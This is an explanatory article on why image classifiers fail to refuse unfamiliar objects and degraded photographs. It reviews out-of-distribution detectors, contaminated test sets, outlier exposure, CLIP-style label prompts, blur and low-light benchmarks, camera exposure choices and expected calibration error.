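Researchers trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using photographs without ink marks, and then tested detectors on photographs with ink. The lesions are reddish, and with the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black ink looks less like anything in the training set. The researchers tried 40 detectors. When the marks had a different colour from the lesions, average AUROC was 7.1 points lower for detectors based on features from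 inside the network, but only 1.5 points lower for those based mainly on the network's output.

Red marks might differ from black ones in other ways, such as size or position. To rule this out, the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts in a set of photographs, and most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test pictures. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training pictures, the dark squares became easier to detect.

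The Σ⁻¹ in the distance formula may explain the gap. It gives less weight to the directions in which the features varied most among the training pictures. Those directions also tended to change with ink colour, so the formula gave little weight to a large change in colour. Removing a few of them from the features narrowed the gap.

The evidence about ink is limited, despite the number of detectors tested. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists only 22 photographs with red ink alone, compared with 839 with black. The advantage of red also disappeared when the detector used features from certain layers of the network. None of these tests used ImageNet-1k, where a classifier must recognize a thousand kinds of object instead of one. Still, the missed marks mattered, because black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points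 and purple ink by about 20.

### Listed objects in the "unknown" pictures

For years, part of the apparent failure rate came from the test pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random pictures from each of the common collections of "unknown" objects and looked for things on the ImageNet-1k list. After leaving out the unclear cases, they got these results:

| Collection | Pictures that show a listed object |
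|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some test categories overlapped with ImageNet-1k labels by definition. Places has a "hayfield" category, and "hay" is one of the labels. In other cases, a listed object was in the background. ImageNet-O may have been especially prone to this, because choosing pictures that the network classified with high confidence also picks up those in which it correctly classified a listed object.

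Some pictures used to test for unlisted objects also contain a listed one, and a classifier that recognises the listed object loses marks. One picture shows a flying fox, which is unlisted, with some oranges behind it. The vision transformer confidently answered "orange", and the test counted that as a failure to refuse. The weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for refusing. In the Species dataset, 57% of the pictures show a listed object. Even a perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar objects would accept about 95% of those pictures, giving it an apparent FPR95 (the share of supposedly unfamiliar pictures accepted at that setting) of 54%.

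Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid this. The name stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects", and they inspected all 5,879 pictures themselves. They also released cleaned samples of eleven older collections. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared these with the full collections, using EVA02-L and the best detector for each. Average FPR95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and on Species it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%. Detectors were evidently better than many published results made them look. (The cleaned samples are small, with only 172 pictures for Species.)

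### Gains that came from the wrong pictures

Other flaws made new detectors look better than they were. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, using the largest logit instead of confidence raised AUROC by 0.033 on OpenImage-O but by only 0.007 on ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures come from the same source as the familiar ones. Some of the gain on OpenImage-O presumably came from differences in style between its pictures and the familiar ones.

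The small remaining gain from using the largest logit instead of confidence came from listed objects that the network had misclassified, because the largest logit ranked them higher. The two rules gave almost the same ranks to the unlisted objects. They also gave almost the same ranks to the listed objects that the network classified correctly, although confidence put these slightly higher.

Suppose the network labels a photograph of a mug "laptop". Mugs are on the label list, so a test of detecting unlisted objects counts accepting the photograph as a success, even though the user sees the wrong answer. For a phone app, it is usually more useful to test whether the detector refuses every wrong answer, whatever the cause. On that test the ranking of the three scores reverses, with an AUROC of 0.869 for confidence, 0.841 for the largest logit and 0.831 for energy.

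The newer scores also react more strongly to how a picture looks. The original ostrich photograph scored higher than 99% of the unlisted pictures under every rule tried. The close-up cropped from it kept the label "ostrich" and the 98% confidence, but it ranked above only 83.7% of the unlisted pictures by the energy score and only about 61% by two more elaborate scores.

The same thing happens on a large scale with drawings. When Yang and colleagues compared sketches of listed objects with photographs of unlisted ones, every rule gave the photographs higher scores more often than not. The AUROC was 0.46 for confidence, 0.40 for energy and 0.26 for the distance to the nearest training pictures. A detector using one of these rules would have to reject many drawings of listed objects, such as mugs, to reject photographs of unlisted ones, such as plates.

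Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found a problem in how researchers fit detectors. Many detectors have settings that researchers must adjust using example pictures of unknown objects. Researchers usually fit the detector on half of a collection of these pictures and test it on the other half. This shows whether the detector has memorised individual pictures, but not whether it has learned to recognise the collection.

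Suppose all the unknown pictures are houseplants, and the network's nearest label for nearly all of them is "flowerpot". A detector trained on half of them could learn to reject anything close to "flowerpot". It would do very well on the other half but would not help with other unknown objects, such as plates.

Lee and Kang measured the difference by fitting the same detector in two ways, once with pictures that included half of the collection used for the test and once with pictures only from other collections. The detectors ranged from one with no adjustable numbers to ones that could use every feature. The table gives average AUROCs for 11 networks trained on ImageNet-1k and six designs trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

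| Detector | ImageNet-1k, same collection | ImageNet-1k, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fitted | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Fitted to 13 summary numbers | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Fitted to all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet-1k, fitting the detector to all the features seemed to add 0.098, but only about a quarter of that gain remained on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector had seemed excellent but did worse there than the unfitted one.

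The results were inflated mainly because the input showed which label a picture was close to, not because of the number of fitted parameters. When Lee and Kang made one detector thousands of times larger without changing its input, its performance on new collections barely changed. If a picture's distances to "toilet seat", "mug" and "laptop" are 9, 3 and 8, sorting them into 3, 8 and 9 keeps the numbers but removes the labels. A detector given the sorted list can't learn a rule about one particular label, and its results were less inflated.

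The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection, then using it everywhere, did not inflate scores. An app developer can therefore tune one constant on a collection of odd photographs without much worry, but has reason to distrust a very high score from a detector that learned from the same kinds of photographs as the test.

### Training with an "unknown" label

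Many people first think of adding an "unknown" label and training the network to use it for pictures of other things. If the three-label network had this label, and a picture of a plate gave the label a logit of 8 alongside the usual 6, 2 and 1, "unknown" would get 88% and "toilet seat" 12%. Warden objects that it is hard to decide which pictures belong under such a label, and the contaminated test sets support this. Filling the "unknown" class with pictures from Places, for example, would train the network to label hay, seashores and scuba divers "unknown", though all three are on the label list.

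The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner makes a more basic objection, that "unknown" is not a natural category. A network can learn to recognize mugs because they share visible features such as handles and rims. Plates, keyboards and faces share only their absence from the label list, which isn't visible in a photograph. A network trained to label some of these objects "unknown" may learn what they look like and still fail to recognize other unlisted objects as unknown.

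But the network doesn't have to find a common feature. It could treat "unknown" as the default and name an object only when there is enough evidence for it. In the simplest case, the "unknown" logit is a constant b, the same for every picture. The label's share is then

p(unknown) = exp(b) / [exp(b) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

and this is more than half exactly when the logarithm of the other exponentials' sum is less than b. That is the energy rule with b as the threshold. With b = 7, the plate's 6.02 is too low, and "unknown" gets 73%. So an "unknown" label can work without a natural category behind it, although it then works no better than the energy score.

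Outlier exposure avoids the extra label. It resembles Hein and colleagues' training with noise, but penalises confidence about pictures of other things, called outliers:

total loss = cross-entropy on listed objects + λ × penalty on outliers

The penalty is lowest when the network gives every label the same probability, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The outliers don't have to resemble each other, because the network is trained to give this same output for all of them.

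Training on outliers can produce large gains, as it did when Liu and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network with web images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports further improvements from a method that also uses the features. During training, the method learns one small set of patterns that can rebuild the features of familiar pictures and another that can rebuild those of outliers. It then tries both sets on a new picture and refuses the picture if the outlier patterns fit better. The method resembles Meinke and Hein's comparison of two sources, but uses patterns instead of probabilities.

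These gains depend on which outliers are used in training. In Hein and colleagues' tests, training with noise hardly changed the results for photographs from CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a network trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-O was drawn. Lee and Kang's finding suggests that a network could learn to recognise the outlier collection itself, which is a reason to be wary of outliers between these extremes too. However, they tested fitted detectors and did not retrain networks. They also cite earlier work in which the advantage of outlier exposure faded as the tests grew larger.

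Anthony and colleagues tried both approaches on skin photographs, using CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles as the outliers. They then tested whether the detectors could flag photographs with colour charts beside the lesion. An "unknown" label gave AUROCs of 0.73 for charts in colours similar to the lesion and 0.65 for other colours. Outlier exposure gave 0.70 and 0.68. The ordinary confidence score gave less than 0.60, so training on animals and vehicles did help to detect colour charts. But the Mahalanobis distance, which needed no outliers, scored above 0.95. The comparison gives the distance an advantage, because the researchers could choose the best of 66 places in the network to measure it, while each outlier method had a single setting.

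Outliers are easier to choose for a narrow app. A developer whose users point their phones at plates can collect photographs of plates. Turner's objection applies fully only when the app has to refuse everything that anybody might photograph.

### Labels that the user types in

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and later models like it have no fixed label list. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training brings the two lists close together when the text describes the picture. To classify a photograph, a user types in the possible labels, and the program compares the photograph with each one.

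The comparison produces a similarity, which the program usually divides by a small number, such as 0.01, and puts through softmax. If a plate's similarities to "toilet seat", "mug" and "laptop" are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.25, dividing by 0.01 gives 30, 26 and 25. The gaps of 4 and 5 are the same as in the earlier example, so "toilet seat" again gets 97.6%. The list is easy to change because the labels are typed in, but the percentages are still calculated as if the right answer were on it.

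The obvious remedy is to type in more labels. A method called NegLabel adds many names of things that the app doesn't care about and scores a picture by the listed labels' share of the total:

score = (sum over listed labels) / (sum over listed labels + sum over extra labels)

Each sum adds the exponentials of the divided similarities. If the extra labels include "plate", with a similarity of 0.33, the listed labels' share falls to about 5%, and the program rejects the picture.

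Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models of this kind with the thousand ImageNet-1k labels and different sets of extra labels. One set had 5,000 dictionary words chosen because they were far from every listed label. For another, GPT-5.4 suggested about 19,600 close relatives of the listed labels. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Extra labels | iNaturalist plants | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
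|---|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 41.8% | 60.9% | 79.7% |
| Dictionary words | 1.2% | 44.9% | 74.6% |
| Close relatives from GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.4% | 58.6% |
| Both | 5.2% | 40.7% | 58.8% |
| The correct names of the unlisted objects | (not available) | 5.3% | 13.8% |

Dictionary words almost solved the problem for plants but helped little with the lookalikes, which required the names of close relatives. The last row uses labels that an app could not have in practice, since nobody knows in advance what people will photograph. It shows, however, that the models can usually tell a listed object from its lookalike when both names are available. With both names, the best model, SigLIP2-g, accepted only 6% of the lookalikes, compared with 51% for the best set of labels that an app could use.

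A list of alternative labels thus helps a great deal, even without an estimate of how probable the picture is. The list serves as the background source, and it works only to the extent that it covers the objects that appear in the pictures. A kitchen app could get much of the benefit by adding "plate", "bowl" and "saucepan".

Without such a list, these models reject unfamiliar objects less reliably than the best ordinary classifiers. On NINCO, they accepted an average of 60.9% of unfamiliar images using confidence alone and 40.7% using both sets of extra labels, while EVA02-L accepted 16.9% with its best detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP was not competitive on NINCO, and the newer models have not changed that result.

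Models that answer in sentences can name a plate even if "plate" is not on a label list. Rozumnyi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 this way, letting it give either an ImageNet-1k label or its own description. They treated its answers as one clue among several and left the decision to human annotators. They did not include it in their comparison of detectors, so their results don't show how often such a model would decline to answer if an app made it choose from a list without the right label. An app can avoid forcing that choice by asking for a free description and then using ordinary code to check whether the object is on its list. The app would still depend on the description being right, and the description would not come with a calibrated confidence percentage to check.

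## Tests with dark, blurred and noisy pictures

Unlike a plate, a mug is on the label list, so a mug in a dark kitchen poses a different problem. The easiest way to test a classifier on such pictures is to darken good photographs on a computer, but the results look little like photographs taken in the dark. If a program multiplies every pixel value by 0.1, the mug gets darker, but its outline stays sharp and its surface stays smooth. A camera in a dark kitchen collects less light, and everything it does to compensate makes the picture worse in some other way.

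### What a camera does in poor light

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies at random. If the average is N, the typical variation is the square root of N. A pixel that collects about 2,500 photons is typically off by about 50, or 2%, while one that collects about 25 is off by about 5, or 20%. The camera can amplify the weaker signal to give the picture normal brightness, but this also amplifies the error, so a plain white mug looks speckled.

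Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017), in *Dirty Pixels*, use a formula for the brightness y that a pixel records:

y = clip[α · Poisson(x/α) + Gaussian(0, σ²)]

In this formula, x is the brightness that a camera without noise would record, on a scale from 0 to 1. α is the brightness that one photon adds, and the camera has to use a large α in poor light. Poisson(x/α) is a random photon count with an average of x/α. The Gaussian term is noise from the camera's electronics, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For a pixel with x = 0.25, an α of 0.0001 means 2,500 photons on average, and an α of 0.01 means 25.

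*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains the drawback of using each of three camera settings to brighten a picture. A higher ISO makes the picture brighter but adds noise. A slower shutter collects more light but blurs anything that moves, and blurs the whole picture if the photographer's hand shakes. A wider aperture (the opening in the lens) also lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus.

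Most cameras choose these settings automatically, so a photograph taken in a dark kitchen may be nearly as bright as one taken in daylight, but grainy, smeared and partly out of focus. Software can smooth the grain afterwards, but it has only the sensor's signal to work from.

### Blur added to sharp photographs

Tests of blur are older and simpler than tests of low light. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) blurred the standard ImageNet test photographs by computer and tested VGG-16, then a widely used network, on them. A badly focused lens spreads each point of light over a small disc, so they imitated this blur by averaging the pixels within a disc. They also imitated the blur caused by a moving object and by a shaking hand.

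They then retrained the network for three epochs (passes through the training photographs) with blurred pictures mixed in. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose right label is among the network's five best guesses. The disc sizes and motion length are for pictures whose shorter side is 384 pixels.

| Test pictures | Original network | Retrained with out-of-focus pictures | Retrained with shaken pictures |
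|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Out of focus, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.4% | 87.8% |
| Out of focus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Sideways motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |

The original network often mislabelled blurred pictures, but usually with less confidence. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is low when one label gets nearly all of the percentage and high when many labels share it. Average entropy rose from 1.18 for sharp pictures to 2.61 at a blur radius of 4 and 3.80 at a radius of 8. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, these values match an even split among about 3, 14 and 45 labels. This resembles the drift towards a constant answer that Kang and colleagues later described, though 45 labels is still far fewer than all 1,000.

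Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the blurred pictures must still have contained enough information to identify most of the objects. The original network had not learned to use this information, but the retrained network learned to from labelled examples, without estimating p(x).

The effect of retraining depends on which pictures are used. Retraining with out-of-focus pictures slightly lowered accuracy on pictures blurred by sideways motion, while retraining with shaken pictures improved accuracy on every kind of blur in the table. When the researchers retrained only with pictures blurred at a radius of 8, accuracy reached 88.4% on those pictures but fell to 16.1% on sharp ones. Retraining a classifier for bad photographs therefore requires keeping good ones in the training set.

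Another remedy is to remove the blur before classifying. The researchers gave a deblurring program the exact shape of the blur, and the original network then scored 87.0% on a sample of the pictures. Retraining had practically the same result on that sample, but the program took about four minutes per picture, and a phone app wouldn't have the exact shape of the blur.

Shrinking the picture is a much easier measure. When the researchers enlarged the out-of-focus pictures to a shorter side of 512 pixels, top-5 accuracy at a blur radius of 8 pixels was 22.5%, compared with 61.0% at 256 pixels. The blur disc has a radius of about 10.7 pixels in the larger version and 5.3 in the smaller. At 128 pixels, however, the network's accuracy on sharp pictures dropped to 76.1%.

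### A simulated phone camera

To reproduce the noise and blur of a real phone, Diamond and colleagues photographed test charts with the rear camera of a Nexus 5. They measured how much noise it produced at different light levels and how much the lens blurred different parts of the picture. They then applied these flaws to all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs and classified the results with Inception-v4, a more accurate successor to the network in the talking camera.

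Accuracy in the next table counts only the network's first choice. Lux is a unit of illumination.

| Light level | Noise only | Noise and blur from the edge of the lens |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 80.2% | 67.6% |
| 96 lux | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 24 lux | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| 12 lux | 71.3% | 53.3% |
| 6 lux | 63.6% | 37.7% |
| 3 lux | 45.5% | 19.7% |

In the hardest setting, accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. The paper describes its range as moonlight to standard indoor lighting, but a full moon gives well under 1 lux, so even the darkest simulated light is brighter than real moonlight. The hardest setting also applies the blur from the edge of the lens to the whole picture, so it represents an object near the edge of the frame better than one in the middle, where the lens hardly lowered accuracy.

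Noise and blur together lowered accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest. Blur alone reduced the network's accuracy to 84% of its original level. At 3 lux, the same proportional loss would have lowered accuracy from 45.5% to about 38%, but blur lowered it to 19.7%. A test that applies one flaw at a time may therefore underestimate how often a classifier will be wrong in a dark kitchen.

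Removing noise with standard programs before classifying the pictures did not reliably improve accuracy. At 3 lux without blur, one program raised accuracy only from 45.5% to 47.4%, and another lowered it to 32.2%. Retraining the classifier on simulated photographs raised accuracy to 64.5%. Training a noise-removal stage and the classifier together gave the best result, 69.6%. The pictures from this combined system were noisier than those from the standard programs but kept more fine detail, which the classifier evidently used. However, the researchers trained a separate version for each light level and type of blur, so anyone using the system would need to know both in advance.

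In one example, Inception-v4 labelled a noisy picture of jelly beans "library", then "vending machine" after a standard program had removed the noise. It may have made these mistakes because jelly beans, libraries and vending machines are all full of small coloured shapes packed closely together.

### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which lets researchers compare their networks on the same damaged pictures. The set contains the ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each applied at five strengths from mild to severe.

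Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the older network on Jetpac's demonstration phones:

corruption error = (network's error rates summed over five strengths) / (AlexNet's error rates summed over five strengths)

The result is a percentage of AlexNet's error rate. AlexNet gets 88.6% of the noisy pictures wrong, so a network that scores 80 on noise gets about 71% of them wrong, not 80%. The table converts several scores for a ResNet-50 in this way.

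| Corruption | AlexNet's error rate | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | (not applicable) | 24% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 | 61% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| Out of focus | 82.0% | 75 | 62% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Photon noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% |

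Changes in brightness did much less harm than noise or blur. This makes sense because a brightness change keeps most of the detail in a picture, while noise and blur hide it. The result suggests that a dim but clean photograph of the mug is much easier to classify than a bright, grainy one, although ImageNet-C does not test the combined effect of a dark room.

Progress up to 2019 was less impressive than it looks from the corruption errors. Across all 15 corruptions, AlexNet's average error rate works out at about 79% and ResNet-50's at about 61%. But ResNet-50 also had a much lower error rate on clean pictures. Corruption added about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 37 to ResNet-50's, so the newer network was more accurate overall but lost at least as much accuracy to corruption.

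Removing noise increased errors here too. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a noise-removal program on every picture, ResNet-50's average corruption error rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the program blurred fine detail in pictures that had little or no noise. Adjusting local contrast instead, and briefly retraining on the adjusted pictures, lowered the average from 76.7 to 74.5.

Image damage too slight to bother a person can also change the label. In a companion test, the researchers added tiny amounts of noise to clean photographs, and ResNet-50's top label changed about 14% of the time. When a phone classifies live video in poor light, the noise differs in every frame, so the label may flicker between two answers even when the phone is still.

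### Photographs taken in a dark room

Every test so far degraded pictures after they were taken. Baek and colleagues instead displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 200 categories, on a large screen in an otherwise completely dark room with two ceiling lamps. They photographed each one repeatedly with the lamps on and off. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

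For the half used in testing, the researchers tried three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, giving 27 combinations. The slowest shutter speed (a quarter of a second) lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, the widest aperture lets in about ten times as much as the narrowest, and the highest ISO amplifies 64 times as much as the lowest. The brightest combination is therefore about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. Some of the pictures are too damaged to recognise. The researchers also took five photographs of each image on automatic exposure under each lighting condition.

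The next table gives the accuracy of several networks. "Best setting" is the manual setting with the highest accuracy, which the researchers found using the correct labels. It shows how accurate a network could be with a good choice of setting, but a camera in use would have to choose it without those labels.

| Network | Parameters | Original images | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best setting |
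|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

ResNet-50 scored lower on the automatic setting than on the average manual setting, even though that average includes the ruined pictures. Baek and colleagues point out that automatic exposure is designed to make pictures look good to people, not to help classifiers. The room may also have contributed, since a camera that measures light over a mostly dark frame tends to make a lit screen too bright.

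In some comparisons, the choice of setting mattered more than the choice of network. EfficientNet-B0, which is small enough for a phone, scored 83.8% with the best setting. That beats OpenCLIP-h on automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters, but falls slightly short of DINOv2-g, the largest network in the test.

Switching off the lamps made less difference than changing the camera settings. On automatic exposure, switching them off lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points in the four networks compared. With a fixed manual setting, the lamps changed accuracy by as much as 18.2 points, so no single setting is right for every room. These figures probably understate the effect of darkness on real objects, because a screen, unlike a mug, gives off its own light and stays visible when the lamps are off.

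In the researchers' examples, some pictures from the settings where the networks did best were so pale that people would struggle to make out the object, while some from the worst settings were fairly clear. A programmer who judges a few photographs good enough by eye may therefore misjudge how well a classifier will do.

### Detector scores for badly exposed pictures

Baek and colleagues also tested whether scores from existing detectors could separate usable photographs from ruined ones. With EfficientNet-B0, the scores clearly separated ordinary ImageNet pictures from photographs of textures, which are not among the classifier's classes. The scores for ImageNet-ES pictures spread across the whole range between these two groups and overlapped both.

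This spread is reasonable, because ImageNet-ES ranges from nearly perfect photographs to unrecognisable ones. The researchers therefore switched to a more practical standard of accepting the classifier's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

By this standard, the old confidence score worked better than two of the newest methods. Across the 54 combinations of lighting and manual settings, average confidence tracked accuracy fairly closely. ViM, a method that also checks whether a picture's features follow the patterns of the training pictures, gave sharply higher scores as accuracy approached zero, so it tended to accept pictures from the worst settings. Yet ViM was the best of the five methods at detecting unlisted objects.

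ViM's failure is evidence against the idea that checking for familiarity would solve the problem. A nearly blank photograph may produce weak features that don't break any pattern, just as the plain density checks gave high scores to flat colours. Some of Bitterwolf and colleagues' detectors had the same weakness with artificial black frames. Confidence did better here because it measures whether the picture contains evidence for one label over the others, and a ruined picture contains little such evidence.

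Accuracy figures don't show which labels a network gave when it was wrong. For a completely black frame, a programmer can find the label and its confidence by running the network once, because every such frame is the same grid of numbers and a given network always gives it the same result. The label depends on the constants in the network's layers, so another network may give a different one. Photographs taken with the lens covered contain a little noise, so a careful programmer would also try several of those.

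### Retraining or changing the camera settings

Retraining worked very well for artificial blur, so Baek and colleagues tested whether it would also help with their photographs. A ResNet-50 retrained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, cropped and flipped in the usual ways, scored 49.6% on ImageNet-ES, their set of real photographs. Adding two elaborate kinds of computer-generated distortion to the training pictures raised accuracy from 51.0% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, where the distortions are also simulated. It slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES, to 49.1%.

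When they instead replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from their own camera, leaving out those too distorted to identify, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose to 55.8%. The gain is modest and may be smaller elsewhere, because the training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room. By comparison, the best camera setting raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 50.2% to 80.1%. A better exposure records details that a bad one misses, while retraining can help a network use details that are present but hard to see.

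*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) proposes Lens, a practical way to choose camera settings. The camera photographs the same scene with several settings, and Lens keeps the photograph that the classifier labels with the highest confidence. This method doesn't need the right answer or any change to the network. The paper also introduces ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Printed pictures are more realistic than pictures on a screen because paper only reflects the light in the room.

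In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared Lens with their own method, MVP, which combines several photographs. The table shows the accuracy of systems based on the same version of CLIP, the model that matches pictures with typed labels. That version scored 89.0% on the original images.

| Method | Photographs of a screen | Photographs of prints |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 52.6% | 39.5% |
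| Automatic exposure, with the best adjustment afterwards | 58.2% | 41.7% |
| Lens (most confident of 27 settings) | 84.4% | 64.7% |
| MVP (vote among five settings) | 87.9% | 67.3% |

Automatic exposure did even worse on prints than on a screen, so its poor results cannot be due only to photographing a bright screen in a dark room. Adjustments made after taking the photograph helped only a little. Adding versions of the picture with altered brightness and colour generally made those adjustments less effective, presumably because altering a picture this way cannot restore detail that the sensor did not record. Choosing a better exposure helped far more, but even MVP got almost a third of the prints wrong.

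Lens relies on confidence, which can be high for the wrong reasons. Im and colleagues found that when Lens led to a wrong answer, the chosen photograph's features were often unusually far from those of normal ImageNet pictures. MVP therefore measures that distance and keeps the five closest of 27 photographs. It makes 64 versions of each by cropping and flipping, keeps the 3% of versions with the lowest entropy, and gives the label predicted for most of them.

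The distance is a rough measure of how familiar a picture looks, so MVP comes close to giving the camera a model of which pictures are likely to occur. Such models can rate a plain scene above a cluttered one, but MVP avoids this problem because its candidates all show the same scene and differ only in exposure.

However, the check itself adds little. When the researchers skipped it and used versions of all 27 photographs, accuracy was still 87.3% on screens and 66.4% on prints. Most of the improvement over automatic exposure comes from using several exposures and ignoring the uncertain ones. The distance also has to be calculated from the network's early layers, which respond to simple features of a picture. When it was calculated from the last layer instead, accuracy on prints dropped to 20.0%.

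Taking 27 photographs took 2.41 seconds per scene. With six photographs, MVP still scored 86.7% on screens and 63.8% on prints, but the scene must stay still. Im and colleagues suggest using it with fixed cameras for monitoring and inspection. They timed their system on a powerful desktop graphics card. A phone app can get some of the benefit more simply by asking the user to turn on a light and try again.

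### Networks that have already seen bad photographs

Most of these tests assume that the network learned from clean pictures. That is still true of many small networks, including the popular MobileNet trained on ImageNet-1k, but much less so of models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C.

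They argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how these models cope with something new. A high score may only mean that a model has seen similar damage before. This distinction matters for predicting how a model will handle a kind of damage that nobody has tested. It hardly matters to somebody with a blurred photograph of a mug, because the model gives the right answer either way.

To measure that, the researchers invented six distortions unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another covers it with stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares in a chessboard pattern. They reduced the task to 16 broad categories, such as dog, chair and bottle, and compared 58 models with 19 people in a laboratory. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category.

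The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. They were far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and the chessboard pattern, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that redraws the picture as bent vertical lines. Tests a few years earlier had found people well ahead. But each comparison uses the best of many models for that distortion, so any one downloaded model may not do as well. Older ResNets were still far behind people on the more complex distortions.

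None of the six distortions imitates a dark or blurred photograph, so this result is not evidence that the problem with cameras is solved. ImageNet-ES tests this more directly. When the pictures came from a camera on automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 percentage points of accuracy, while OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g, both trained on very large collections, lost 16 and 10. Broader training removed much of the loss, but only in networks far too large for most cheap devices.

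Nearly all of this evidence also starts from photographs that somebody thought worth sharing. Vasiljevic and colleagues note that people usually upload the best of several attempts, and the ImageNet photographs came from such uploads. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) uses pictures taken by blind people, who cannot check the result before sending it. Five paid workers examined each picture for blur, poor light, a finger over the lens, missing parts of the object and the wrong rotation. They also judged whether a sighted person could recognise enough in the picture to describe it. Developers could sensibly use that judgement to decide which pictures a classifier should refuse.

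## Whether stated confidence falls as accuracy falls

When Vasiljevic and colleagues blurred ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 spread its percentages over more and more labels, so its confidence fell along with its accuracy. It matters to app users whether the two fall by similar amounts. If accuracy drops from 80% to 30% in a dark kitchen and average confidence also drops to 30%, the app can display a low percentage or refuse to answer. If confidence drops only to 70%, most of the answers are wrong but look fairly reliable.

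### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort n answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. The table gives an example with 100 answers in two bins.

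| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 95% | 51 (85%) | 0.10 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and the formula adds the sizes of the two gaps, so they don't cancel. With all 100 answers in a single bin, the average confidence would be 81% and the accuracy 77%, giving an ECE of only 0.04. Because the ECE depends on the bins, and some researchers use 10 while others use 100, figures from different papers are not strictly comparable. With any choice of bins, though, the ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall average confidence and overall accuracy.

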